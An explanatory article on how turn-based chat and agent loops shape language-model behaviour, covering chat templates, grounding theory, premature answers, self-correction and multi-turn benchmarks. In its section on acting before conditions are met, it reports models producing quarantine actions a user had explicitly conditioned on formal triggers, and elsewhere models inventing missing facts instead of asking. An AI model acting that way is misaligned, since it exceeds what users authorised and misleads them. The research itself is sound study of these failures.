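# How the turn-based chat format shapes AI deliberation, oversight and agent behavior

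## What a turn is, for a chat model and for an agent

People usually use large language models, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through turn-based chat. A person sends a message, the model replies, and the person may then write again. Each side's uninterrupted contribution is a turn. Unlike a listener in a spoken conversation, the model normally receives nothing from the person until they send their message, and nothing more while it is replying.

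Some researchers and companies consider the turn-based format a serious limit. A model that has one reply to satisfy the user may answer before it knows enough, and a person who sees only finished turns may not find a mistake until much work already depends on it. Both worries have grown as companies have turned chat models into agents, which use tools to do things like run code or search the web. A single agent turn can contain hundreds of actions. It is hard to tell how much the format itself causes these problems, because developers also train and test models in ways that could produce the same behavior.

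### One sequence of text

A language model continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with open models, explains that chat models do this too. Developers first train a "base" model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it (train it further) on text laid out as a series of messages. When someone chats with the finished model, software labels each message with a role and joins the messages into one sequence, with special tokens between them. The common roles are user, assistant (the model) and system, which holds standing instructions on how the model should act. The special tokens vary from model to model. Two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, use different ones, and either would perform far worse with the wrong set.

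The software usually adds a marker at the end of the sequence to open the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model then generates text until it produces the special token that ends the turn, and the user can write again. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, the reference for one family of open models, specifies one token to open every turn and another to close it, whoever is speaking. The model generates the closing token the same way it generates words, so its training largely determines when the turn ends. The format allows a turn to be a short question or several pages long.

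The format does fix when the model can receive input. The model computes nothing until the whole message arrives, so it has no access to the user's pauses, deletions or half-typed thoughts. Once it starts generating, it receives nothing new until it finishes or someone interrupts it. Both points come from Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* (2026), which announces a rival design. The company has a product to promote, but *Enabling Real-Time Conversations with Minimal Training Costs* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already given much the same description. That paper traces the limit to the architecture of ordinary language models, which have a single channel and at any moment either process input or produce output. A user who wants to interrupt has to press a stop button. Researchers can retrain a model to take in new input while it produces output, which makes it a full-duplex model,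 as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did in *Beyond the Turn-Based Game* (2024).

Asking the user a question is awkward for the same reason. Suppose someone wants help choosing the technology for a mobile app but hasn't said which phones it must run on. The request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the model needs to do the task correctly. The model can ask a clarifying question, but in plain chat it has to send that question as its reply and end its turn, which leaves the user without an answer. Or it can guess the missing details and offer a full solution, perhaps with a question at the end. A full solution given before the model has the information it needs is called a premature answer.

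Many current models also have a reasoning phase, in which the model writes text for itself before replying. This lets it test ideas and change its mind within a turn, though without new information from the user. Gemma 4 writes its reasoning in a separate channel, which applications usually hide. Google tells developers to remove the reasoning before the next turn and to keep it only between tool calls within one turn. The next turn therefore starts from what the model told the user, without the alternatives it rejected. For long-running agents, Google suggests feeding back a summary of the earlier reasoning so that the model doesn't keep repeating it.

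### How an agent stretches a turn

A single turn in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can include many actions, as Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The model receives the user's message together with instructions and a list of available tools. It then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for a single action such as reading a file. If it produces a tool call, the program around the model carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn.

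In Bolin's lighthearted example, a user asks an agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The agent reads the file, makes its changes and reports that it has added the diagram. The user's correction, that the diagram is missing the bike shed, comes after the agent has treated the work as complete.

Some formats distinguish between pausing to act and finishing. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for its Llama models, describes an end-of-message token that marks where the model stops so that software can run a tool. A separate end-of-turn token marks where the model "has determined that it has finished" with the user's message. An agent may thus hand control to a program many times in one turn before returning it to the user.

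The reply also serves a different purpose. In plain chat it is the work itself, but the main product of an agent's turn is often the code on the user's machine, as Bolin points out, and the reply only describes that work. Codex sends the whole history, including earlier tool calls, with every new turn. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. The agent then works from a condensed version of what it did and what the user told it.

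Some products let the user send input between the steps of a long turn. In Replit's *Message queue*, a help page for its coding agent, a follow-up message can either "steer" the active turn or wait in a queue for the next one. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* explains that its software inserts a steering message just before the next run of the model, which receives it as a new user message. For example, a user who has asked for a login system built on one method might decide on another while the work is under way. GitHub describes the feature as best-effort, and if the turn finishes first, the message moves to the next turn. New input therefore has to wait only until the current run of the model ends, which in plain chat is the whole reply but in an agent may be a single step.

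Steering lets the user send the agent a message during a run, and a question tool lets the agent ask the user something. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents a question tool called AskUserQuestion. When Claude calls it, the run pauses, the application shows the question to the user, and the work resumes with the answer. The same mechanism handles permission prompts, which request a person's approval for one action before the agent takes it. Anthropic contrasts this pause with a normal conversation turn, where Claude finishes and waits for the next message. The tool therefore lets Claude ask a question partway through a task without ending its turn.

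The run can stay paused indefinitely, so the tool helps only if somebody is there to answer, or comes back. Each call can carry one to four questions with two to four options each, so the model has to predict the plausible answers in advance, though an application can add a box for free text. Helper agents that the main agent starts cannot use the tool. The main agent also loses it if a developer restricts the agent to a list of tools that leaves this one out. When an agent fails to ask, its configuration may therefore be the reason, and one should check that before drawing conclusions about the model.

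### Grounding: how people check that they have been understood

The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that saying a sentence is not enough to communicate it. On their account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener then accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she understood it. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. Its aim is a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", so a casual remark needs less grounding than a telephone number.

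Listeners commonly show that they have understood by giving a small acknowledgment, such as a nod or an "uh huh", without taking a turn, by responding with a next turn that fits, or by visibly continuing to pay attention. A model in plain chat can offer only the fitting next turn, and that turn is its entire reply. The user may therefore not discover a misunderstanding until the model has finished a piece of work based on it.

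People try to ground with the least combined effort, and how much effort they need depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect this, and Thinking Machines uses three of them in its case against turns. Copresence means the two parties share the same physical environment, so they can usually see what the other is doing and looking at. Contemporality (Clark and Brennan spell it "cotemporality") means one party receives a message at roughly the time the other produces it. Simultaneity means both can send and receive at once, as when a listener smiles while the speaker is mid-sentence. The 1991 chapter rates face-to-face talk and email on all three, and its definitions extend easily to chat with a model.

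| | Face-to-face talk | Email | Chat with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Yes | No | No |
| Contemporality | Yes | No | Mostly: the reply can appear as the model generates it, but the user's message arrives whole |
| Simultaneity | Yes | No | No |

The medium in the chapter closest to today's chat is keyboard teleconferencing, in which two people typed to each other over a network. Some versions sent a line only when the typist pressed the return key, and Clark and Brennan class those as cotemporal but not simultaneous. Another program, called talk, showed both people's typing letter by letter in two halves of the screen. Typed conversation could therefore be simultaneous decades ago, so the lack of simultaneity in model chat isn't inherent to text. An agent on a long run is closer to email, because its user may read about the work long after the agent did it.

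Clark and Brennan therefore predict that people will try to do more within a turn when changing speakers takes a lot of effort, which bears directly on premature answers. They apply this prediction to a 1984 study by Cohen, in which tutors explained to students how to assemble a pump. Clark and Brennan report that tutors on the telephone first got the student to identify a part, waited for confirmation, and only then said what to do with it. Tutors at a keyboard put the identification and the instruction into one turn. Clark and Brennan expect this to cause more misunderstandings, and expect those misunderstandings to take more effort to repair.

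This is probably the best theoretical reason to suspect the format, but the theory explains what people do by the effort they want to save, and we need not assume that a language model limits its typing to save effort. What a model does in a chat window depends on its training, which may include a great deal of text written by people who faced exactly these demands on their effort. The theory applies more clearly to the user, for whom correcting a long reply is more work than saying "no, the other one" halfway through a sentence.

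One advantage of written turns is that they leave a record either party can review. A medium can therefore be quite good for inspecting work afterwards even if it is poor for agreeing on what the work should be. Clark and Brennan cite a study of working groups that preferred to negotiate and reach consensus face to face but preferred email for assigning tasks and reporting progress.

### Interface, training and evaluation

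Thinking Machines argues that people are dropping out of work with AI because the interface has no room for them. In the same announcement, the company notes that AI labs often treat the ability to work autonomously as a model's most important capability. These two explanations call for different remedies. Discussions of "the chat format" tend to conflate at least three things.

The interface is what the software lets each party do, and when. It includes whether a message can reach the model mid-turn, whether the model has a tool for asking questions, and what the user sees before the turn ends. A developer can change much of this without changing the model.

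Developers also shape how a model responds by training it on preference labels, which are judgments that one output is better than another. If the person giving the label sees only a single reply, they can't take into account that a short question would have led to a better result two turns later. An answer may then win the comparison just because it looks complete, and a model trained on many such comparisons could tend to answer rather than ask in any interface.

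*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes the dominant way of testing reasoning models as static and turn-based, in which the model receives a fixed problem and generates a complete response while nothing else changes. When such a test states everything the task requires, a clarifying question has no use, and a scorer looking for an answer will mark it as a failure. High scores on these tests therefore reveal little about how a model handles an incomplete request. Testing that requires someone to supply the missing information, and researchers often use a user simulator, a program (usually another language model) that plays the user. Simulators cost little and can repeat the same conversation thousands of times, but their results apply to people only to the extent that they behave like people, who forget things, change their minds and sometimes stop answering.

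Experiments can separate the effects of training, interface and evaluation by changing one and holding the other two fixed. If a retrained model starts asking good questions in the same chat window, the window was not what prevented it from doing so before. If an unchanged model asks questions only once it has a tool for asking them, the interface made a difference. A model that does well when given a whole task at once but badly when given the same task in pieces has a weakness that single-turn tests don't detect, though the gap alone doesn't show whether training or the interface caused it.

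The complaints about turn-based chat can be stated as three factual questions. Does the format make a model commit to an answer before it has the information it needs? Does it lose information, either details the user adds late or doubts the model leaves out of its reply? Does it limit people's ability to check the work by showing it to them only once it is hard to redirect?

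## Committing to an answer within one reply

A language model can commit itself to an answer with the first word of its reply. It generates each token from all the tokens before it, including its own, so an opening "Yes" becomes part of the input for everything that follows. The model cannot delete a word it has written. It can correct itself later in the reply, but early chat models seldom did.

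### Answering first and justifying afterwards

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied the consequences in OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT (which then ran on GPT-3.5). They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and another asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. Each question in the third set listed twelve one-way flights and asked whether a traveler could get from one city to another. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%, before giving any explanation.

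In one case, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is prime. GPT-4 said no, because 9791 can be factored into 13 × 751. But 13 × 751 is 9763, and 9791 is prime. In a new session, the researchers asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and whether it is divisible by 751, and GPT-4 correctly answered no both times. A number that isn't prime has factors, so after the opening "No" in the first session, the natural next sentence was one that named them, and any pair GPT-4 named for 9791 would have been wrong.

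In what Zhang and colleagues call snowballing, an early mistake leads the model to make further false claims that it would reject if asked about them separately. They measured this by extracting the false claims from wrong answers and asking the same model about them in a new session. Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-4 recognized 87% of its errors and ChatGPT 67%. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 96.6% for flight routes to 36.9% for factorizations, so with prime numbers it often just didn't know. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) later added an open model, Llama 2, which recognized 94% of its errors.

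They attribute the wrong first word to the limited amount of computation a model does for each token. Tracing a route takes steps that each depend on the one before, and theoretical work suggests that a model cannot do them all in the computation for a single token. That theory rests on standard but unproven conjectures and applies only to problems above a certain size, so it doesn't strictly show that a five-digit number is too hard.

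Adding "Let's think step by step" to each question, so that the models reasoned before answering, cut the average error rate from 60.1% to 9.4% for ChatGPT and from 83.4% to 3.9% for GPT-4. The starting rates look worse than they are because the correct answer was always yes for the prime numbers and always no for the other two sets, so a model that leaned the wrong way would fail most of a set. But the improvement is hard to dismiss, and it took place in the same format of one message and one reply. The models could reason before answering in that format, but they usually didn't unless asked.

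Snowballing still occurred inside the reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then used the nonexistent flight in its next step. GPT-4 made only 58 mistakes across the three tasks when it reasoned first, but 55 of them involved snowballing.

### Mistakes in the model's own turn

The boundary between turns also affects whether a model corrects a mistake. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open models without a reasoning phase the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the simplest example, the mistake is the claim that 1 + 1 equals 3. The model corrected this when the user wrote it, but ended its turn without a correction when the claim was in its own reply.

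Tsui measures the gap as the relative drop in the model's accuracy when the mistake is in its own turn instead of the user's. The average drop was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80 in 100 mistakes in a user's message would recover from only about 28 in 100 in its own reply.

Adding "Wait" after the mistake cut the gap by 89.3%, so the models could often make the correction but didn't start it. Tsui attributes this to training data. In several common fine-tuning datasets for models without a reasoning phase, the median example contains no words that might mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the gap by 76.0%.

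Planted mistakes are easier to study than natural ones but may exaggerate the problem. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Zhang and colleagues' figures are far higher, probably because they picked out the false claim and asked about it directly.

### Does longer thinking prevent premature answers?

Today's reasoning models can try 13, find that it doesn't divide 9791, and move on before they start their reply to the user. For questions that more computation can settle, the results of the 2023 experiment are now mostly out of date.

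The model must still reply when it finishes reasoning, though, and reasoning cannot supply a fact that the user left out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg/kg. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A good reply would ask for the weight, or at least point out that it is missing.

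The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some lack information, while others rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. The researchers count a reply as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, whether by asking for clarification, admitting ignorance or explaining what is wrong with the question. Because this definition covers more than good clarifying questions, the scores measure how often models abstain but not how useful those replies are.

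To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention dropped by 24% on average in the reasoning versions. It fell even in math and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on, and the models often invented facts missing from the questions. The researchers also varied the thinking limit of one reasoning model, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more thinking, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly. When information was missing, it abstained about as often on one set of math problems and less often on another. A DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

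The reasoning often contained doubts that the reply left out. *AbstentionBench* found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final answers, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally grasp whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. But a developer can't simply treat every doubt as a reason to abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they got more false alarms, especially from models trained to write "Wait" and criticize their own work.

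Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, which compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if so. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were on average better at it. The reasoning models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning.

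On a sample of the same questions, the 83 participants in the analysis recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models, and took about as long over them as over answerable ones. They had some help, because they saw examples first and then chose between two options, one of which was "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to write an abstention in their own words.

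Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward that penalizes reasoning that continues after the model has settled whether crucial information is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer the answerable questions. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two collections, so the gain in everyday chat may be smaller.

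Still, a change in training improved the models' behavior without a change in format, so the single reply was probably not the main obstacle. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite answers cause much of the problem. They also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, though they doubt it fixes the underlying weakness.

### Acting before the conditions are met

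An agent that answers too early may also act too early. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 209 long conversations in Chinese, tests this in 35 of them. In these, the user sets conditions for an action, and the final message invites the model to go ahead even though the conditions haven't been met.

In one conversation about batches of a pharmaceutical product, the user explains that no batch goes into quarantine without a formal trigger, such as a hold signed by the head of quality assurance or an official laboratory result outside the specification. In later turns the user mentions only weaker signs, including a screenshot of a brief temperature fluctuation and an unsigned draft report. Finally, the user asks for an update to forward to the supply-chain team. The quality lead would like it to list quarantine actions, the people responsible and customer notifications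 for every batch.

The correct reply reports the current state and the pending triggers, without the quarantine table. A model that produces the table scores zero on the task, even if the reply states that there is no quarantine for now and fills in the actions under "notes".

Five of the models came in versions with and without thinking. The scores below are percentages that weight each requirement by its importance.

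| Model | All tasks, without thinking | All tasks, with thinking | Withholding action, without thinking | Withholding action, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 44.7 | 58.7 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.4 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Hy3 preview | 45.2 | 55.7 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| Hy3 | 57.2 | 67.2 | 57.1 | 57.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.0 | 60.1 | 54.4 | 55.9 |

Thinking raised the overall scores by 7.1 to 14.0 points, but the scores for withholding action changed by only −1.4 to +2.6 points. With only 35 tasks, changes that small could be noise. General ability made little difference either. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which came last overall, scored 56.2 on withholding action, and GPT-5.5, which came first overall, scored 60.9.

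Ye and colleagues conclude that the models have a general tendency to act, which they call an action prior. In a side experiment that supports this, they replaced each model's earlier replies in the conversation with GPT-5.5's, or removed them, and the average score for withholding action barely changed. This suggests that the models' own earlier statements probably didn't push them into acting. A simpler explanation might be that training teaches models to give users what they ask for, and in these conversations the user asks for the table in the last message.

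The absolute scores warrant some caution. The researchers chose the 35 tasks from 341 candidates partly for their difficulty, so the scores don't measure how often models act too early in ordinary use. The three judge models also disagreed more about these tasks than about any others they scored. The tests ran from May to July 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

In the side experiment, earlier replies did cause trouble in a different kind of task, where the user keeps revising the details. For example, a user planning a subscription service changes the monthly price from 99 to 79, then to 129, then back to 99. On tasks like this, removing the models' own earlier replies raised the average score from 61.3 to 75.1. A summary that the model wrote several turns ago stays in the history with its outdated price, and the model may use that price again in a later reply.

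### Thinking outside the reply

*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the time a chat model spends waiting for the user. The method splits a request into context that is available early, such as a document or codebase, and a question that comes later. Between turns, the model processes the context, predicts what the user might ask and writes notes. When the question arrives, the model answers from the notes and needs much less time to think.

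The test of this idea splits each math problem into a context and a question that arrives later. One context describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 guarantee Bob a win. Before the question arrives, a model can work out which stack sizes favor Bob.

On two sets of such problems, models with notes needed about a fifth as much computation after the question to reach the same accuracy. More work between turns raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set and 18% on the other. With ten questions about the same context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming computation costs ten times as much while a user is waiting. The benefit was greatest when the question was easy to predict from the context. On the easier math set and in a programming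 test, the benefit disappeared when the model could think at length after the question.

Working between turns can make answers faster, but it doesn't give the model anything the user has left out. It could even make the premature commitment happen earlier. Between turns, Lin and colleagues prompted the model to record the most likely facts when it was uncertain. Several of their prompts for the answering stage then told it not to recompute anything in the notes, so a wrong guess made before the user's question could pass straight into the answer. A successor, *Anticipate and Learn* (2026), uses the idle time to prepare for needs that the system predicts the user will have. It compares this with undirected background searching and with an assistant that only reacts, and one of its measures is how many turns the user has to spend asking questions.

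*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* examines what happens when new information arrives while a model is reasoning. The researchers stopped open models partway through a problem, inserted a correction and let them continue. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In one programming problem, the correction was that a jury's scores start at 1, not 0, and the model went back and forth over whether to believe the original problem or the user's update. The researchers call this self-doubt, and it accounted for roughly 80% of the errors when the correction came 30% of the way through the reasoning.

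Adding a short statement in the model's own voice that it had verified the update came from the user solved the problem on two sets of easier math questions, but helped less with competition math and programming. Putting the update in a new user turn worked slightly less well than placing it inside the reasoning with this statement. Some models also had trouble with a user turn in the middle of their reasoning. Qwen3, for example, supports only one block of reasoning per reply.

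Time pressure could also make models answer too soon. When the researchers asked models to hurry, some abandoned their reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on harder tasks fell by up to 30%. The main experiments used only open models, because companies with closed models don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning.

Two newer systems loosen the fixed order of reading, thinking and answering. The method in *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) lets an existing model, without further training, write its reply while it is still thinking. The first token arrives up to 80 times sooner, and the model keeps the accuracy gains from reasoning. But the method might bring back some of the risk of committing early, since the user sees the first words before the thinking is complete.

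*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a voice assistant that starts reasoning while the user is still speaking. If the user interrupts its answer, the software removes the words the user didn't hear from the record of that answer and marks the interruption. The model then resumes with its earlier thoughts still available.

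## Tasks revealed over several turns: the "lost in conversation" experiments

People often leave details out of their first message and add them later. In one experiment, annotators received fully stated problems to give to a model through a chat window, and they passed on every detail only 34% of the time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites this result and tests what happens when the missing details arrive later, one message at a time. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, and several later studies reuse its method.

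### Cutting a task into pieces

The researchers took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks, each of them stated in full. One is a school math problem about Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. GPT-4o cut each task into pieces, which the researchers call shards, and the researchers then checked and edited the pieces by hand. The first piece gives the overall goal and each of the others adds one detail:

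1. The user wants to know how long it will be until Jay is ready.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

If the pieces arrive in this order, the correct answer based on the first four messages is 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. The fifth message adds that Jay loses two snowballs every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. A model can therefore fail by answering after the first message, when it would have to invent the numbers, or by giving a sensible answer after the fourth and not revising it after the fifth.

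GPT-4o-mini simulates the user and has all the pieces. On each turn it reveals at most one, choosing the piece that best fits the conversation and rephrasing it. If the model asks how many snowballs Jay needs, for example, the simulator can answer with the fourth piece. Nobody tells the model that more details are coming. Other software sorts each reply into one of seven kinds, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt, and scores only the answer attempts. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the simulator has no pieces left to reveal.

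The experiments use three conditions for each task. In the full condition, the model receives the original task in one message. In the split condition, it receives the task in reworded pieces over several turns. In the concatenated condition, it receives all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, which shows whether the rewording alone makes the task harder.

The six types of task are writing Python functions, writing database queries, generating calls to software tools, solving math problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about twenty documents. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on every task in every condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. They also inspected 200 split conversations by hand and found that errors by the simulator or the sorting software had disadvantaged the model in about 2% of them.

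### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Each run gets a score from 0 to 100. Captions and summaries can score anywhere in between, but the other four types of task have a right answer, so a run scores either 0 or 100. From the ten runs of a task, the researchers calculate three numbers:

- Average performance is the mean score.
- Aptitude is the 90th percentile, which estimates how well the model does in its best runs.
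- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between good runs and bad ones.

Suppose a model's average over ten tasks falls from 90 to 60. It might now solve six of the tasks every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve each of nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten, which gives an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90. In the second case the model can still do nearly everything it could before, but a user can't rely on it to succeed in any given run.

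The results look much more like the second case. Splitting the tasks lowered average performance by 39%. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, with the best and worst runs of the same task about 50 points apart. In the concatenated condition, the models kept 95.1% of their performance on the original prompts, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

The contrast between aptitude and unreliability comes partly from how the researchers define them. If a model goes from solving a math problem in all ten runs to solving it in six, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Almost any decline that leaves a few successes will therefore count as unreliability. Still, the figures show that most of the split tasks remained within the models' ability.

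Making the models less random did not solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next token, the unreliability of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fell below 10 in the two single-message conditions but stayed around 30 or higher in split conversations. Laban and colleagues suggest that a one-token difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

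Longer thinking didn't help either. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, kept 64.1% and 60.8% of their full performance, while the other 13 models kept between 50.5% and 66.1%. Unlike in *AbstentionBench*, missing facts can't be the reason, because here the user has supplied everything by the last turn. The reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer on average, and the researchers suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions that the model can confuse with what the user said.

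Two side experiments narrow down the cause. In the first, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a ten-sentence German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither did noticeably worse than with the whole document at once. A translator can finish the first two sentences without knowing the rest, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. The loss therefore arises when a late detail forces the model to redo earlier work, and having several turns is not enough to cause it.

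The second experiment addresses the objection that nobody reveals a task in such tiny pieces. The researchers split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces and ran them on the same two models. Both models became much less reliable with only two pieces, and using more pieces made little further difference.

### What goes wrong in the earlier turns

On four of the six task types, the models usually attempted an answer in their first reply. The timing varied enough to compare only in code and math. In those two, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

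This correlation probably overstates the harm of answering early. Laban and colleagues sorted the conversations by when the model answered, but did not control the timing. Some tasks may both make early answers more likely and be harder to get right.

The stopping rule could also distort the comparison, because a conversation ends at the first correct answer. Suppose a model first attempts an answer on turn 2. If it succeeds on turn 3, the first attempt came two-thirds of the way through the conversation. If it never succeeds and the conversation runs to turn 5, the same attempt came two-fifths of the way through. First attempts would then look later in successful conversations, at least if the researchers measured timing against the turns that took place. Later first attempts also didn't always go with higher scores. R1 scored 66.4 when its first attempt came in the fourth fifth of the conversation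 and 50.2 when it came in the last. To test whether waiting improves scores, researchers would have to make the same model wait in some runs and answer early in others.

For code, database queries and summaries, a model's first attempt in a split conversation was about as long as its answer to the full task, but each later attempt was longer. Laban and colleagues call this answer bloat. They think the model builds on its earlier attempt without removing assumptions that turned out to be wrong. Even correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from the full task, at 850 characters instead of 668.

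Models also gave less weight to the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents on every turn. At the eighth turn, 20% of the citations went to documents from that turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second and third turns.

If models simply lost track of details, repeating the details should help. The researchers tested this on the four types of task that have a right answer. In one version, every new message also repeated everything the user had said before. In the other, the user repeated everything once, in an extra message at the end.

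| Average performance | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Pieces over several turns | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Same, repeating earlier pieces on every turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Same, repeating all pieces in a final message | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Repeating the earlier instructions on every turn recovered 18% of the loss for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. Repeating them only on the final turn recovered about half, but a real assistant can't use that method as easily because it doesn't know which turn will be the last.

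GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received every detail in a single message, but 76.6 when that message followed a conversation that included its own failed attempts. Something in that history lowers the score even when no information is missing, which fits Ye and colleagues' experiment with revised prices. Laban and colleagues accordingly advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to collect everything they have told it, and then to paste the result into a new chat.

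### Newer models, and users who change their minds

The models in the 2025 paper are now old, and its simulated user only adds details. Real users also revise what they said or move on to something else. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, July 2026) adds both kinds of change. The researchers start with an existing benchmark task and invent the turns that lead up to it. By the last turn, the user always wants exactly what the original task specifies, so the benchmark's own scoring still applies. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, add that it should be vegan, change the location to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table.

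The main test has two changes of each kind, for seven turns in all. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on math but only from 86% to 80% on software tasks. The researchers also tested the kinds of change separately:

| Accuracy of GPT 5.5 (%) | Math | Database queries | Web-style search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
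| Details revised | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switch from a related task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Most of the loss on math comes from switching tasks. Gradual revealing, the only change in the 2025 experiments, lowers GPT 5.5's score by just 3 points on math, but by 19 on search. The software column covers only 50 tasks, so GPT 5.5's fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three tasks and could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell only slightly on software, from 86% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%.

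Three models, including GPT 5.1, scored zero on software tasks once the user's wishes changed. According to Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.1 and several other agents used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching and reading files. The zeros therefore depend on that limit as well as on how well the models followed the user's wishes.

Restating the user's wishes again recovered part of the lost performance. When the software added an accurate summary of the current request to every turn, GPT 5.5's score on database queries after a switch rose from 65% to 75%. It scored 80% when it received the whole task at once.

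A benchmark from September 2026 found far larger losses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, introduced Intent-Eval, which reuses 414 of the 2025 tasks. Across eight models, accuracy fell from 91.7% with the whole task in one message to 55.4% with the task in pieces. The average hides enormous differences between types of task, as the results for five of the models show:

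| Whole task → split task (%) | Code | Math | Tool calls | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 87 → 41 | 94 → 43 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 98 → 38 | 99 → 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 94 → 38 | 93 → 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 95 → 51 | 94 → 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 → 25 | 76 → 34 | 93 → 56 | 79 → 22 |

Three of the newer models lost almost nothing on code. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on conversational and agentic coding may be the reason.

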